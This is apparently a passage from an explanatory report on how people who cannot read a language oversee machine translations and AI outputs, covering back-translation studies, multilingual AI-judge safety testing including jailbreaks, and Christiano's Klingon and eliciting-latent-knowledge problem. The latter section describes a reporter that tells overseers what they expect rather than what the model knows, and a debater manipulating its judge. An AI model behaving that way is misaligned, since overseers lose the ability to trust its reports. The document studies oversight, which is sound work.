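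The failure of the red marks here isn't strong evidence against error marks in general. The marks came from a simple model trained on a small set of annotated errors, and that model was poor at finding wrong words even in its own tests.

### Physicians and discharge instructions

Deciding whether to hand over a finished translation is closer to the overseer's task. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, gave 28 sentences from real discharge instructions, with Google Translate's Chinese versions, to 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians had to decide whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. Three bilingual physicians had already rated the translations for adequacy and potential harm, and had found 15 adequate and 13 inadequate.

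All the physicians first decided without help. Then 35 saw the same sentences with a back-translation, again from Google Translate, and 30 saw them with a quality-estimation label. The label came from COMET-QE, a model that scores translations from −1 to 1. Mehandru and colleagues made the scores readable by dividing them into three bands, for translations that keep the meaning, keep most of it, or lose significant parts.

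They scored each decision by whether it was correct, weighted by the physician's confidence. A correct decision with a confidence of 4 out of 5 added 0.8, and an equally confident wrong one subtracted 0.8. The average score, apparently on a scale where 100 is perfect, rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the labels but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with the back-translation.

The back-translation was far better for the translations that could do real harm. The table gives the percentage of physicians who decided correctly on some of these sentences.

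| Instruction | Clinical risk | Back-translation | Quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume two epilepsy drugs and take a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97 | 80 |
| Take two antibiotics for seven days | High | 94 | 53 |
| "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee." | High | 91 | 37 |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89 | 40 |
| Why you fainted | Moderate | 80 | 23 |
| Do not drink or drive while taking a painkiller | Moderate | 71 | 43 |

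The labels explain much of the difference. Nine translations carried a moderate risk or worse, and COMET-QE placed two of them in the top band and five in the middle one. The physicians therefore saw a fairly reassuring label on seven of the nine, and many seem to have believed it.

The back-translation group may also have been more suspicious overall. The quality-label group did better on the adequate translations, as one would expect if clumsy back-translations made the other group hold back good Chinese translations. A hospital might accept that trade, because a wrong dose can do much more harm than taking up an interpreter's time with an unnecessary review. It is a little surprising that most of the harmful errors in the table were still visible to most physicians, because the same system translated in both directions. Somers had criticized this arrangement because the system's errors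 can cancel out.

The physicians' preferences didn't match these results. The quality-label group averaged 2.6 out of 5 when asked how confident they would be using their aid in clinical work, and the back-translation group averaged 1.6. Physicians most wanted a plain indication of whether the translation was correct.

### Four aids compared

In their study of sharing decisions, Ki and colleagues compared four aids. They recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and analysed the answers of 72. Each participant saw 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations. They decided whether each translation was safe to share or needed a bilingual review, then decided again with one of the aids. About 18 people used each aid.

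Five bilingual annotators had settled the correct answers beforehand. Ten translations were safe, though five of them had a minor error such as a misspelling. The other ten needed review. Six of them had an altered meaning, two an omission, one an addition that changed the meaning and one a change of intensity.

xCOMET produced the error highlights, and Llama 3 70B generated the written explanations. AskQE produced the question tables, which showed matching answers in orange and differing ones in blue. All figures in the table are percentages.

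| Aid | Correct before | Correct after | Safe ones shared | Unsafe ones held back | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3 | 64.7 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 10.0 |
| Written explanation | 63.4 | 69.3 | 70.9 | 68.1 | 13.3 |
| Back-translation | 60.3 | 71.6 | 80.5 | 62.2 | 7.2 |
| Question table | 65.9 | 76.5 | 84.8 | 68.7 | 7.8 |

Every aid except the highlights produced a statistically significant improvement. The group given question tables made the most accurate decisions, but it was also the most accurate to begin with. Back-translation brought a slightly larger gain (11.3 percentage points against 10.6), and the two groups' final accuracies don't differ significantly. Ki and colleagues also report the gains relative to starting accuracy, as 18.7% for back-translation and 16.1% for question tables, so accounts of the study can seem inconsistent.

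The ranking is less certain than the reported tests suggest. The reported standard errors match those you would get by treating all 360 decisions per aid as independent, although each person made 20 of them. The detailed results also include wider intervals, from 68.3% to 84.7% for question tables and from 63.1% to 75.6% for written explanations. No group simply looked at each sentence twice, so a second look may account for some of the improvement, though the small gain with error highlights suggests that this effect was modest.

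The last column of the table shows Ki and colleagues' measure of over-reliance. It counts every case in which a participant decided correctly alone and then switched to the wrong answer after seeing the aid. By this measure, the two aids that gave an assessment caused more over-reliance than the two that invited a comparison.

However, the measure combines switching to share an unsafe translation with switching to hold back a safe one, and these mistakes have very different consequences. Participants made the first, dangerous switch about equally often with every aid. They made it 16 times with highlights, 17 with explanations, 16 with back-translation and 12 with question tables, out of about 180 decisions on unsafe translations per aid. Most of the difference between aids came from safe translations. Written explanations led participants to hold back 31 that they had correctly chosen to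 share, while back-translations led them to hold back only 10.

The far more common failure was deciding to share an unsafe translation and keeping that decision after seeing the aid. This happened 66 times with highlights, 52 with back-translations, 44 with question tables and 40 with written explanations. On unsafe translations alone, explanations were about as good as question tables and somewhat better than back-translations, but they also made readers doubt good translations.

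Participants gave explanations, back-translations and question tables the same average helpfulness rating, 4.39 out of 5, so they couldn't have identified the better aids by how useful they felt. One participant who didn't know Spanish liked the explanations because they "gave me the answers."

### Why a comparison may beat a verdict

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, a 2025 study of casual translation users, found that people who didn't know both languages relied too much on translations. They did so because they had no way to evaluate the translations and didn't know what else to do, not because they were confident in them. Back-translations and question tables give such people a method. They can look for a difference between two English texts and judge whether it matters.

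That second step uses knowledge the aid lacks. A physician knows which mistakes in a list of antibiotics could hurt a patient, while a general quality score may count a wrong dose as one small error in a fluent sentence. A comparison also limits the damage from a bad alert. A reader who sees that the answers differ only in "ill" and "sick" can dismiss the alert, which she couldn't do with a red mark on a Spanish word she doesn't understand.

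The experiments don't isolate this effect, though. The assessments were often wrong, as with the seven harmful Chinese translations that received fairly reassuring labels. With a more accurate model, the verdict might have been the better aid. Llama 3 70B is weak by 2026 standards, and a current model would probably write better explanations. The question tables also weren't purely a comparison, since the colours directed readers to the rows that differed. A fair test would give one group a verdict and another a comparison, with both aids revealing the same errors.

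Comparison aids also fail when the renderer repairs an error. Quality estimation might still flag the error because it evaluates the output directly. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of aid, which makes sense because the aids have different weaknesses, but their experiment tested them only separately.

### From twenty sentences to ordinary use

Half of the translations in the COVID-19 experiment contained planted errors that made them unsafe. Real errors are usually rarer. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of discharge instructions in which 2% of Google Translate's Spanish sentences and 8% of its Chinese ones could have caused significant harm.

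The invented batch from the previous section has 50 wrong sentences in 1,000, a lower error rate than in the experiment. If readers performed as they did in the experiment, they would hold back about 25 of the wrong sentences and 254 of the good ones without an aid. With question tables, they would hold back 34 wrong sentences and 144 good ones. With written explanations, they would also hold back 34 wrong sentences, but 276 good ones. Even with question tables, about 1.9% of the sentences they shared would be wrong, compared with 3.4% without an aid. Real readers might do worse, because people who rarely see errors tend to stop looking for them.

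The planted errors probably also favoured the comparison aids. Most of them changed the meaning of an otherwise normal sentence, and a renderer is unlikely to correct a sentence that already makes sense. Only one of the ten unsafe translations had a kind of error that AskQE had difficulty with in its own tests, a change of intensity. English and Spanish are also among the languages that translation systems handle best. With a less common language, the back-translation would probably contain more errors and cause more false alarms. The items were also single sentences, for which two or three questions can cover most of the content, while a long document would need many more.

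No direct replication from 2026 seems to exist. The closest follow-up is *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), a study of spoken requests. In it, 174 English-speaking senders recorded messages for a pharmacy, a hotel and similar settings, and four AI systems translated the recordings into Portuguese. Portuguese speakers then answered up to ten questions about each translation, and bilingual validators marked the answers. The senders rated how usable each translation was, first when they had only the Portuguese text, which they couldn't read, and again after seeing how the exchange had gone.

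Before seeing any evidence, the three groups of senders gave average ratings between 3.68 and 4.06 out of 5. All three averages fell after they saw it, most sharply among native Hindi speakers, from 3.76 to 3.35. The share of correct answers predicted the final ratings much better than standard quality scores did, partly because the senders had just seen the answers. The result therefore isn't independent evidence that questions find the errors that matter. The study didn't measure whether senders made better decisions.

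The design does remove one weakness of AskQE. The people answering the questions read the Portuguese itself, so no back-translation could repair an error before they saw it. They didn't need to know English, because Attanasio and colleagues had the questions translated into Portuguese. Marking the answers still required someone who knew both languages.

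## Working with few or no readers of the language

Most of the experiments so far relied on bilingual people, if only to settle the correct answers. Such people are hard to find for many languages, and paying them to read everything a heavily used AI system writes would be too expensive. The usual substitute is an *AI judge*, a language model that reads an output in its original language and labels it, for example as acceptable or unacceptable.

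An overseer with a few bilingual readers can have them check the judge on a sample and use the results to correct its counts. Without any such readers, she has nothing to check the judge against.

### An AI judge in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by AI safety institutes and government offices from several countries, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The institutes wanted to know whether AI models' safeguards hold up outside English, and whether they could rely on an AI judge to find out. They translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English and nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and *jailbreaking*, which means tricking a model into ignoring its instructions.

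A third model, the judge, labelled each response as acceptable or not, and as a refusal or not. Annotators who knew the language then gave their own labels, which took precedence. The judge and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of labels in six of the ten languages.

| Language | Disagreement (%) | An example from the annotators' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9 | In one dataset, the judge accepted 59 of the 111 responses that annotators found unacceptable. |
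| Telugu | 15.0 | The judge accepted step-by-step help with a deepfake advert because the response discussed ethics. |
| Mandarin | 10.6 | The judge accepted a response that leaked the first letter of a user's name. |
| Farsi | 8.9 | The judge often missed refusals that didn't come at the start of a response. |
| French | 8.3 | The judge accepted "I can remind you that it is not 'Delta012'", which gives away the password. |
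| Korean | 6.7 | "4ever" did not count as a match for "F0r3v3r". |

The most common cause of disagreement was a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would need and suggested talking to a lawyer. The judge rated this as factual and suitably cautious, but the annotator thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead. Jailbreaking produced the most disagreements in every non-English language where the institutes tested it.

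Some errors did depend on language and culture. Direct refusals are impolite in Farsi, so the models often explained themselves first and declined later, where the judge overlooked the refusal. The judge also accepted an English ballad about a gunslinger named Caleb who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected a similar Farsi story about a man with an Afghan name on the grounds that it endorsed illegal weapons. The Cantonese annotator complained that the judge ignored regional context.

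The percentages are a poor guide to how well the judge reads each language. Lack of training text can't fully explain the gaps, because Japanese had the largest while Malay and Kiswahili stayed at or below 5%. The rates also seem to include disagreements about refusals, which matter less for safety. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed on whether a response was acceptable 97% of the time. Many responses also weren't in the language of the prompt. One model answered most Telugu prompts in English, and the two models rarely answered fully in Cantonese.

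The human labels also have problems. One person labelled all the Farsi responses, and another labelled all the Telugu ones. Four Korean reviewers sometimes disagreed sharply, and the same reviewer could change their mind on a second reading. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) summarized this testing in February 2025, so a current judge might do better.

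The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, draws on this exercise in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on testing whether models would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. The brief advises developers to validate an AI judge separately in each language and cultural context before relying on it. It also advises them to report results by language and by how much the human raters disagreed, because a single overall score can hide a language in which the judge fails.

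The Forum wants native speakers who also know the risk area to design and grade these tests. Someone fluent in Telugu who knows no biology may not recognize a dangerous answer. Few people have both skills, so the Forum suggests testing a set of priority languages fully, giving others basic coverage and setting a minimum safety standard for the rest. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages than ordinary use would justify, since an attacker can pick the language with the weakest safeguards.

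Researchers often skip this validation. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched the main archive of language-technology research by keyword and found 650 papers on AI judges, of which only 33 used one to evaluate outputs in a multilingual or low-resource setting. The survey found that results were inconsistent and that researchers tended to trust the judge too much. Only one of the 33 papers combined the verdicts of several judges.

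### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose an AI judge flags a share *p* of a batch of outputs as unacceptable. Its *sensitivity*, *s*, is the share of unacceptable outputs that it flags, and its *specificity*, *c*, is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. If the true share of unacceptable outputs is *t*, the flags come from two sources:

*p* = *st* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *t*)

The first term is the unacceptable outputs that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *t* gives

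*t* = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. To estimate *s* and *c*, bilingual readers label a sample of outputs that the judge has also labelled. The sample must include some outputs that the judge passed, because checking only its alerts shows how many are false but not how many bad outputs it missed.

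Suppose the judge flags 12% of 1,000 outputs and has a specificity of 95%. The table works out two cases.

| | Sensitivity 70% | Sensitivity 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable outputs | 108 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 75 | 80 |
| False alarms | 45 | 40 |
| Total flagged | 120 | 120 |
| True rate of unacceptable outputs | 10.8% | 20% |
| Unacceptable share of the outputs that pass | 3.7% | 13.6% |

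The overseer sees 120 flags in both cases. If she measures the judge's sensitivity as 70% in Spanish and applies that figure to Telugu, where it is 40%, she will report that about 11% of the Telugu outputs are bad when the true rate is 20%. The outputs that the judge passes in Telugu are also nearly four times as likely to be bad, and she can't use the correction to identify the bad ones.

A weak judge also makes the corrected figure unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) attributes this to the denominator, *s* + *c* − 1, which shrinks as the judge gets worse. In the example, each percentage point of error in the flag rate moves the estimate by 1.5 points at 70% sensitivity and by 2.9 points at 40%. If the judge flags good and bad outputs equally often, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no estimate.

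A judge that flags nothing is also uninformative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that found only about a fifth of the defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions. On one dataset it reported no defects, and no formula can recover the true rate from that result. If such a judge flags one output in ten, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the sensitivity and specificity one assumes. The paper offers that range only as a rough illustration, but a low count from an insensitive judge clearly doesn't show that defects are rare.

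The precision of the estimate also depends on how many outputs the readers label. Suppose bilingual readers label a random sample of 200 outputs and find 20 unacceptable ones, of which the judge had flagged 14. The measured sensitivity is 70%, but with only 20 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. If the judge flags 12% of outputs and has 95% specificity, the true rate of unacceptable outputs could be anywhere from 8% to 17%. The readers' own count, 20 out of 200, gives an equally narrow interval of about 6% to 15%, so the overseer could have estimated the rate for that batch without the judge.

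The correction becomes more useful when the overseer can measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them on later batches that nobody reads. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs to correct an AI judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs drawn from different reviews of scientific papers. This assumes that both rates stay the same across the whole set.

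The Japanese data from the joint test allow a small check of that assumption. In one dataset, annotators found 81 unacceptable responses among 400 from one model, and the judge had flagged 41 of them. For the other model, they found 30 among 400, and the judge had flagged 11. The judge's sensitivity was therefore 51% for the first model and 37% for the second, with no false alarms for either. If the overseer used the first model's sensitivity to correct the second model's count, she would estimate 5.4% unacceptable responses, when the annotators found 7.5%. If she used the second model's sensitivity to correct the first model's count, she would estimate 28%, when they found 20%.

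With so few cases, chance could explain the difference between 51% and 37%. The lack of false alarms is also a little suspicious, because the annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked and may have been reluctant to overrule a verdict of "unacceptable".

If readers can label a random sample of every new batch, the overseer doesn't need the judge to behave the same everywhere. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also covers an estimator called PPI++, which starts from the readers' rate on the sample and adds

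λ × (the judge's flag rate on the whole batch − its flag rate on the sample).

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the readers' labels. If the two are unrelated, λ is near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the readers' count. This method seems the safer choice for a language in which nobody has tested the judge, if the overseer can find readers for each batch.

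### When nobody reads both languages

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed the extreme version of the problem in 2020. Suppose we have plenty of English text and plenty of text in an alien language, which he called Klingon after the one in *Star Trek*, but no translations between them and nobody who speaks both. We train a language model on all of the text, and it becomes fluent in both languages. It must have learned a lot about what Klingon words mean, or it couldn't continue Klingon text so well. Christiano asked how we could train it to explain those meanings in English.

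Christiano wanted a model that would translate each sentence and also explain idioms and indicate uncertainty, for example by describing a word as referring to a small animal, probably something like a frog. Methods for learning to translate without paired texts already existed, but he doubted that they would draw on everything the model had learned, and they couldn't produce such explanations.

Developers usually train a model to be helpful by having people compare its answers and rewarding the better ones. Raters who can't read the language can't tell which of two English explanations is better, so a true answer and a merely plausible one get the same rating. A fluent invention could score higher than an honest answer that expresses doubt.

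Christiano and the people who responded to him discussed several remedies.

One suggestion was to check translations for consistency, starting with an English text whose opening already has a Klingon translation. A translator continues the Klingon, the language model scores how natural the continuation is after that opening, and training rewards natural continuations. This method needs a correct translation to start from, and it rewards Klingon that fits the context whether or not it means the same as the English. Translating the Klingon back into English wouldn't establish that the meanings match either, since matching errors in the two directions cancel out.

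The overseer could give the model an English sentence to complete, such as one reporting what scholars decided a Klingon phrase meant. At best, the model would predict what human scholars would conclude after studying Klingon. That might be useful, but it wouldn't give people access to anything the model understands better than those scholars would.

Two copies of the model could debate a translation in front of a human judge. Suppose one claims that "qapla" means "great success" and the other claims it means "minor success". The evidence is spread thinly over thousands of passages that use the word. To interpret any one of them, the debaters have to agree on what the rest of the passage means, which may be just as hard as the original question. The model may also be unable to cite its evidence, just as a fluent Spanish speaker can't list all the sentences from which she learned a word.

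**Debate over a dictionary.** To avoid arguing word by word, each debater could write a complete English–Klingon dictionary. The human judge would pick a random Klingon passage and decide which dictionary helped more. Christiano replied that training would require many such debates, and that writing a whole dictionary for each would take too much work. Much of what a speaker knows doesn't fit in a dictionary, which is why someone with only a Spanish dictionary translates badly. A debater could also win by manipulating the judge. The judge still needs a standard for "helped more", and Christiano thought the best one was whether the dictionary helped a person predict the next Klingon word.

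**Learned explanations.** Christiano's suggestion builds on that standard. A second model, the *helper*, explains Klingon phrases in English. A person reads a Klingon passage with the helper's explanations and guesses the next word, and training rewards the helper when the guess is right. The person then uses the helper to evaluate proposed translations, and those evaluations train the translator.

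This gives a training signal without a bilingual person, because the text contains the real next word. But the helper can earn its reward without explaining anything. If a passage lists fruits and the next one is a pineapple, the helper could just tell the person the next Klingon word. It could also claim that the text is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza, and the person would guess correctly but come away with a false idea of the passage.

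Training should remove explanations whose errors lead to wrong guesses, but it does nothing about a false explanation that predicts just as well as the true one. Christiano hoped to favour helpers that mostly explain what terms mean. He knew of no credible way to build that preference into a large neural network, and described the whole scheme as a vague hope.

### Eliciting what a model knows

Christiano chose translation because he expected the same difficulty to appear wherever a model learns something that people haven't. If a model recommends a business plan based on an intuition formed from many other plans, there may be no argument that the user can check. Hiring better-informed people won't help if nobody has learned what the model has. The user can then trust the advice, or reject it and perhaps lose out to competitors who follow such advice. She could also judge the model only by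 measured results, but that rewards improving the measurements instead of the thing she cares about.

Christiano and colleagues later named the general problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. A *reporter* is a system trained to answer questions about another model's knowledge. People reward it when its answers match what they believe to be true. One kind of reporter would look up the model's knowledge and put it into words, while another would predict what the people will believe. Both earn the full reward on every question where the people are right. Where the people are mistaken, the second kind earns more, so training may well produce a reporter that gives the answers they expect.

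In the Klingon case, the first reporter gives the true translation and the second gives whatever English seems most likely to the reader. A concealed error in a back-translation is a milder version of the second case, because the overseer again gets the sentence she expects. A bilingual reader can find out how often this happens in Spanish, but nobody can do so in Klingon unless the texts themselves contain enough evidence to rule out the wrong translations. Overseers could read the model's activations directly instead of asking it for a translation, but a text description of the activations may also be unfaithful.

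### When text alone could be enough

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) asked when unpaired texts contain enough evidence for translation, with sperm whales in mind. They define a correct translation as the one that a "mermaid", fluent in both English and whale, would give. No such person exists, but the definition establishes what counts as an error.

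They start with a set of possible translators and assume that the correct one is among them. Each translator turns every source text into a different English text. The learner has *m* source texts and a *prior*, a model that estimates how plausible an English text is as a translation from the source language. It picks the translator whose translations are most plausible taken together. In symbols, it chooses *f* to maximize

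ρ(*f*(*x*₁)) × ρ(*f*(*x*₂)) × … × ρ(*f*(*xₘ*)),

where ρ is the prior and *x*₁ to *xₘ* are the source texts. The error is the share of source texts that *f* translates differently from the mermaid.

A single plausible sentence is weak evidence that a translation is correct, but a translator also has to be consistent across a whole text. In one example, a correct translation says that the speaker just got back from the reef, and then that there were a lot of sea turtles at the reef. A wrong translation says in the first paragraph that the speaker came from the ocean basin. GPT-3 rated the two first paragraphs about equally likely, but it rated the whole correct text about 10,000 times as likely as the whole wrong one, because the wrong one is inconsistent.

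A translator that always rendered "reef" as "basin" would report turtles in the ocean basin, which is implausible. It could mistranslate "turtle" too, but then every other passage about turtles would have to make sense with the new word. With enough text, a badly wrong translator should eventually produce something absurd.

They prove this for two simplified kinds of language. In the *knowledge graph* model, every sentence states a relation between two things, such as "sharks eat salmon". One example has three Welsh sentences: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". It has four English sentences: "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small crustaceans).

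The Welsh words can be matched to English ones without any translated sentences, because the pattern of who eats whom fits only one way. "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, and only sharks eat their own kind in the English, so "siarc" means "shark". The remaining word in the third sentence, "eog", means "salmon", because that is the only other thing the sharks eat. That leaves "bennog" for "herring", which the salmon eat.

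For randomly generated languages of this kind, the error of the chosen translator is, with at least 99% probability, at most a constant times

(log *n*) / (α²*d*) + (1/α) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*).

Here *n* is the number of things English speakers can talk about, and *r* is the number speakers of the source language can talk about. *d* is the average number of relations per thing, a rough measure of how complex the language is. α ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the *common ground*, or how far the two groups agree about which relations hold.

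Collecting more source texts reduces the second term but not the first, so some errors may remain however much text the learner has. The first term halves if the language states twice as many relations per thing, and quadruples if there is half as much common ground. A richer language can therefore make up for less common ground, because more relations per thing leave fewer ways to fit the wrong words to the pattern.

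The *common nonsense* model assumes no structure in the source language. It assumes only that the world rules out a random share α of texts in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A wrong translator will sooner or later turn a real source text into nonsense. The error is at most a constant times

log |Θ| / (α × min(*m*, |*T*|)),

where |Θ| is the number of possible translators and |*T*| is the number of texts in the source language. log |Θ| is roughly the number of bits needed to describe a translator. More nonsense to rule out lowers the error, and so does more text, until the learner has seen the whole language. A more flexible translator needs more of both. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound: for some sets of translators, no method can do much better.

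These results show that translation without any bilingual evidence is possible in principle, but they are far from a guarantee that an overseer could use. In the simulation of the knowledge graph model, the source language had nine things and the English side had ten. For languages of that size, the constants in the full formula are so large that the upper limit on the error rate is above 100, even with perfect common ground and unlimited text, although an error rate can't exceed 1. The simulations showed the predicted trends, but only on artificial languages. The theory also ignores how long it would take to search for the best translator.

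The restriction on translators is the bigger obstacle for Christiano's problem, because the bounds are useful only if the set of translators is small compared with the language. A large language model that composes each English sentence freely is about as unrestricted as a translator can be. It can adjust its wording case by case to keep everything plausible, so plausibility no longer rules out wrong translations. An overseer would want a translator too simple to invent a coherent story.

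The method is also biased towards expected meanings. If whales say things to which the prior assigns almost no probability, a correct translator gets a low score for those passages. One surprising message among millions won't matter much, because the same translator has to handle all the others. But a prior that is wrong about a whole subject could mislead the learner badly.

### Testing a translator without reference translations

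Goldwasser and colleagues considered how anyone would know that such a translator worked. They suggest that millions of fluent translations that stay consistent over time would be a good sign. But they also describe two beings who converse through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural, so neither has any reason to complain.

In *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) use theoretical arguments and proof-of-concept experiments to argue that, for a sufficiently complex language, the English outputs alone may be enough to evaluate a translator. Their test translates a conversation one turn at a time and checks how often the English makes more sense in the original order than in a shuffled one. A translator that invents fluent but unrelated sentences should do no better than chance, because its turns don't follow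 from one another. The turns have to be translated separately because the translator could otherwise make up a coherent conversation. A consistent mistake that keeps the conversation coherent, such as translating the word for "reef" as "basin" throughout, might still pass.

Translations of languages that AI systems invent are easier to check than translations of whale communication. Agents that train together on a shared task can develop their own code. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025), Levy, Paradise and colleagues apply translation methods that need no paired texts to such codes. Nobody is bilingual here either, but researchers set the task, so they at least know what the agents had to tell each other and can compare a proposed translation with that.

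Another approach is to check what people or agents can do with the translations. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026), AI agents play a game in which they can exchange messages before giving their orders. In some games all the players use one language, while in others two groups use different languages and a translation system translates their messages to each other. If the translated games turn out similarly to the single-language ones, the translation has kept what the players needed.

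That comparison is informative only if messages affect the outcome, so the design includes games without messages and games with random ones. If players do just as well with random messages, even a terrible translator would pass the test. The game can catch the natural-sounding but faulty conversation that Goldwasser and colleagues described, because a player who acts on a mistranslated promise may do worse as a result. The test needs competent players on each side but nobody who knows both languages. It can detect only errors that change how the game goes.

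## Grammar trees that generate the text in several languages

With Grammatical Framework (GF), the overseer first approves a tree, and the grammar then generates the text from it. Back-translation, question tables and AI judges instead start from a finished text that she can't read. Work on GF began at a Xerox research centre in 1998, according to *Abstract Syntax as Interlingua* (Ranta, Angelov and colleagues, 2020). Its first uses were pharmaceutical texts, mathematics and tourist phrasebooks, where authors need only a limited range of sentences.

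The tree serves as an *interlingua*, a representation that several languages share. Translating directly between twelve languages takes 132 translators, one for each direction between each pair. With an interlingua it takes 24, because each language needs only one translator into the shared form and one out of it.

### One instruction in English and Finnish

A GF grammar has two parts. The *abstract syntax* defines types of meaning and the functions that build them. The *concrete syntax* of each language has a rule for every function, and together these rules turn a tree into a sentence. A small constructed grammar for machine instructions might have this abstract syntax:

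```
Operator : Person
Engine   : Machine
Stop     : Machine -> Action
Must     : Person -> Action -> Instruction
May      : Person -> Action -> Instruction
```

The last type in each line is what the function produces, and any types before it are what it needs. `Stop` needs a machine and produces an action. `Must` needs a person and an action and produces an instruction. `Must Operator (Stop Engine)` is a valid tree, but `Must Engine (Stop Operator)` isn't, because an engine is not a person. Ranta and colleagues describe a grammar that similarly allows "John likes beer" and rules out "beer likes John".

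The English rule for `Must` puts the word "must" between the person and the action. The Finnish rule also has to set the grammatical cases, because "täytyy" (must) requires the person in the genitive and the object in the nominative. With "saa" (may), these cases are reversed.

| | Obligation | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | `Must Operator (Stop Engine)` | `May Operator (Stop Engine)` |
| English | The operator must stop the engine. | The operator may stop the engine. |
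| Finnish | Käyttäjän täytyy pysäyttää moottori. | Käyttäjä saa pysäyttää moottorin. |

Replacing `Must` with `May` changes one word in English and three in Finnish. The Finnish grammar stores each word's forms in a table, and the rule picks the right one. The tree doesn't specify grammatical cases, so the overseer doesn't need to know about them.

Oksanen's fine-tuned back-translator often turned a weakened obligation back into "must". That can't happen here, because the same tree generates both the Finnish and the English sentence. If someone chooses `May` by mistake, both sentences will express permission, and the overseer will see "may".

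People who write such grammars rarely write the case rules themselves, because GF has a library that covers the word forms and sentence structure of about 40 languages. Linguists maintain the library, and experts in a subject use it to write functions such as `Must`. Adding a language to the library takes one person two to six months.

The library's own trees describe sentence structure rather than meaning, so translating through them is less safe. English "I like this" becomes "questo mi piace" in Italian, literally "this pleases me", so the subject and object swap places. Negation can cause a more dangerous mistake. A tree that represented a prohibition only as "must" plus a negation would produce "The operator must not stop the engine" in English but "Der Bediener muss den Motor nicht abstellen" in German, which means that the operator doesn't have to stop it. A safe grammar needs a separate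 function for prohibitions, with a German rule that uses "darf nicht". If the grammar's author overlooked this, a reader could not detect the problem from the English sentence.

### The tree as a certificate

Often the text to be translated already exists, so the system has to parse it to find the tree. Ranta proposed delivering this tree with the translation as a certificate. The overseer can compare the original with the English sentence that the grammar generates from the tree. Ranta and colleagues later argued that even a neural parser, whose workings nobody can follow, could supply the tree, because the user can inspect the result independently.

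The check resembles back-translation, since the overseer compares two English texts. But a back-translation is made from the Finnish, while this English sentence is made from the tree. It can't hide an error in the Finnish by correcting it, as a back-translation can, but it can't reveal the error either, so it is evidence only about the tree.

An overseer who reads only English can use the English generated from the tree to catch parsing errors, such as "must" read as "may", a dropped condition or a confusion about who does what to whom, but she can't catch a wrong tree that produces the same English as the right one. For example, "Replace old bolts and washers" may or may not mean that the washers are old too. The two readings have different trees and may need different Spanish translations, but both trees produce the same English. To see which tree the parser chose, she would have to look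 at it or ask for a more explicit paraphrase.

Word senses cause the same difficulty. One of Ranta's examples is a customer review: "Fast and friendly service, they know my order when I walk in the door!" The English generated from its tree is almost identical, but the Finnish and Swedish versions use "järjestys" and "ordning", which mean order as in arrangement or sequence. A customer's order in a café is a "tilaus" in Finnish and a "beställning" in Swedish. The tree has a single entry for the noun "order", so the English looks right whichever sense the other languages express.

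A better dictionary would have a separate entry for each sense of a word. WordNet, a database of word senses that GF can use, gives each sense a short definition, such as "a social unit living together" for one sense of "family". A tool could show these definitions next to the English sentence and let the overseer reject a wrong sense. She would still have to trust that the dictionary links each sense to the right Finnish word.

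She must also trust the rules for the other language, which she can't check by reading the English. Ranta and colleagues give an example of such rules failing. GF's library can join two relative clauses with "and", but Japanese allows this only when the relative pronoun is the subject of both. In the other cases, the grammar still generates Japanese sentences, which are ungrammatical. Someone who reads Japanese has to find such faults.

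Even a correct tree and correct rules can produce a sentence that the reader misunderstands. "If a man owns a donkey, it beats him" becomes "si un homme possède un âne, il le bat" in French, which can equally mean that the man beats the donkey. Ranta's remedy is to add a step that works out what each pronoun refers to and replaces it with a noun where necessary, which here gives "l'âne le bat" (the donkey beats him). An overseer who reads only English wouldn't know that the original French sentence was ambiguous.

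### Results in limited domains

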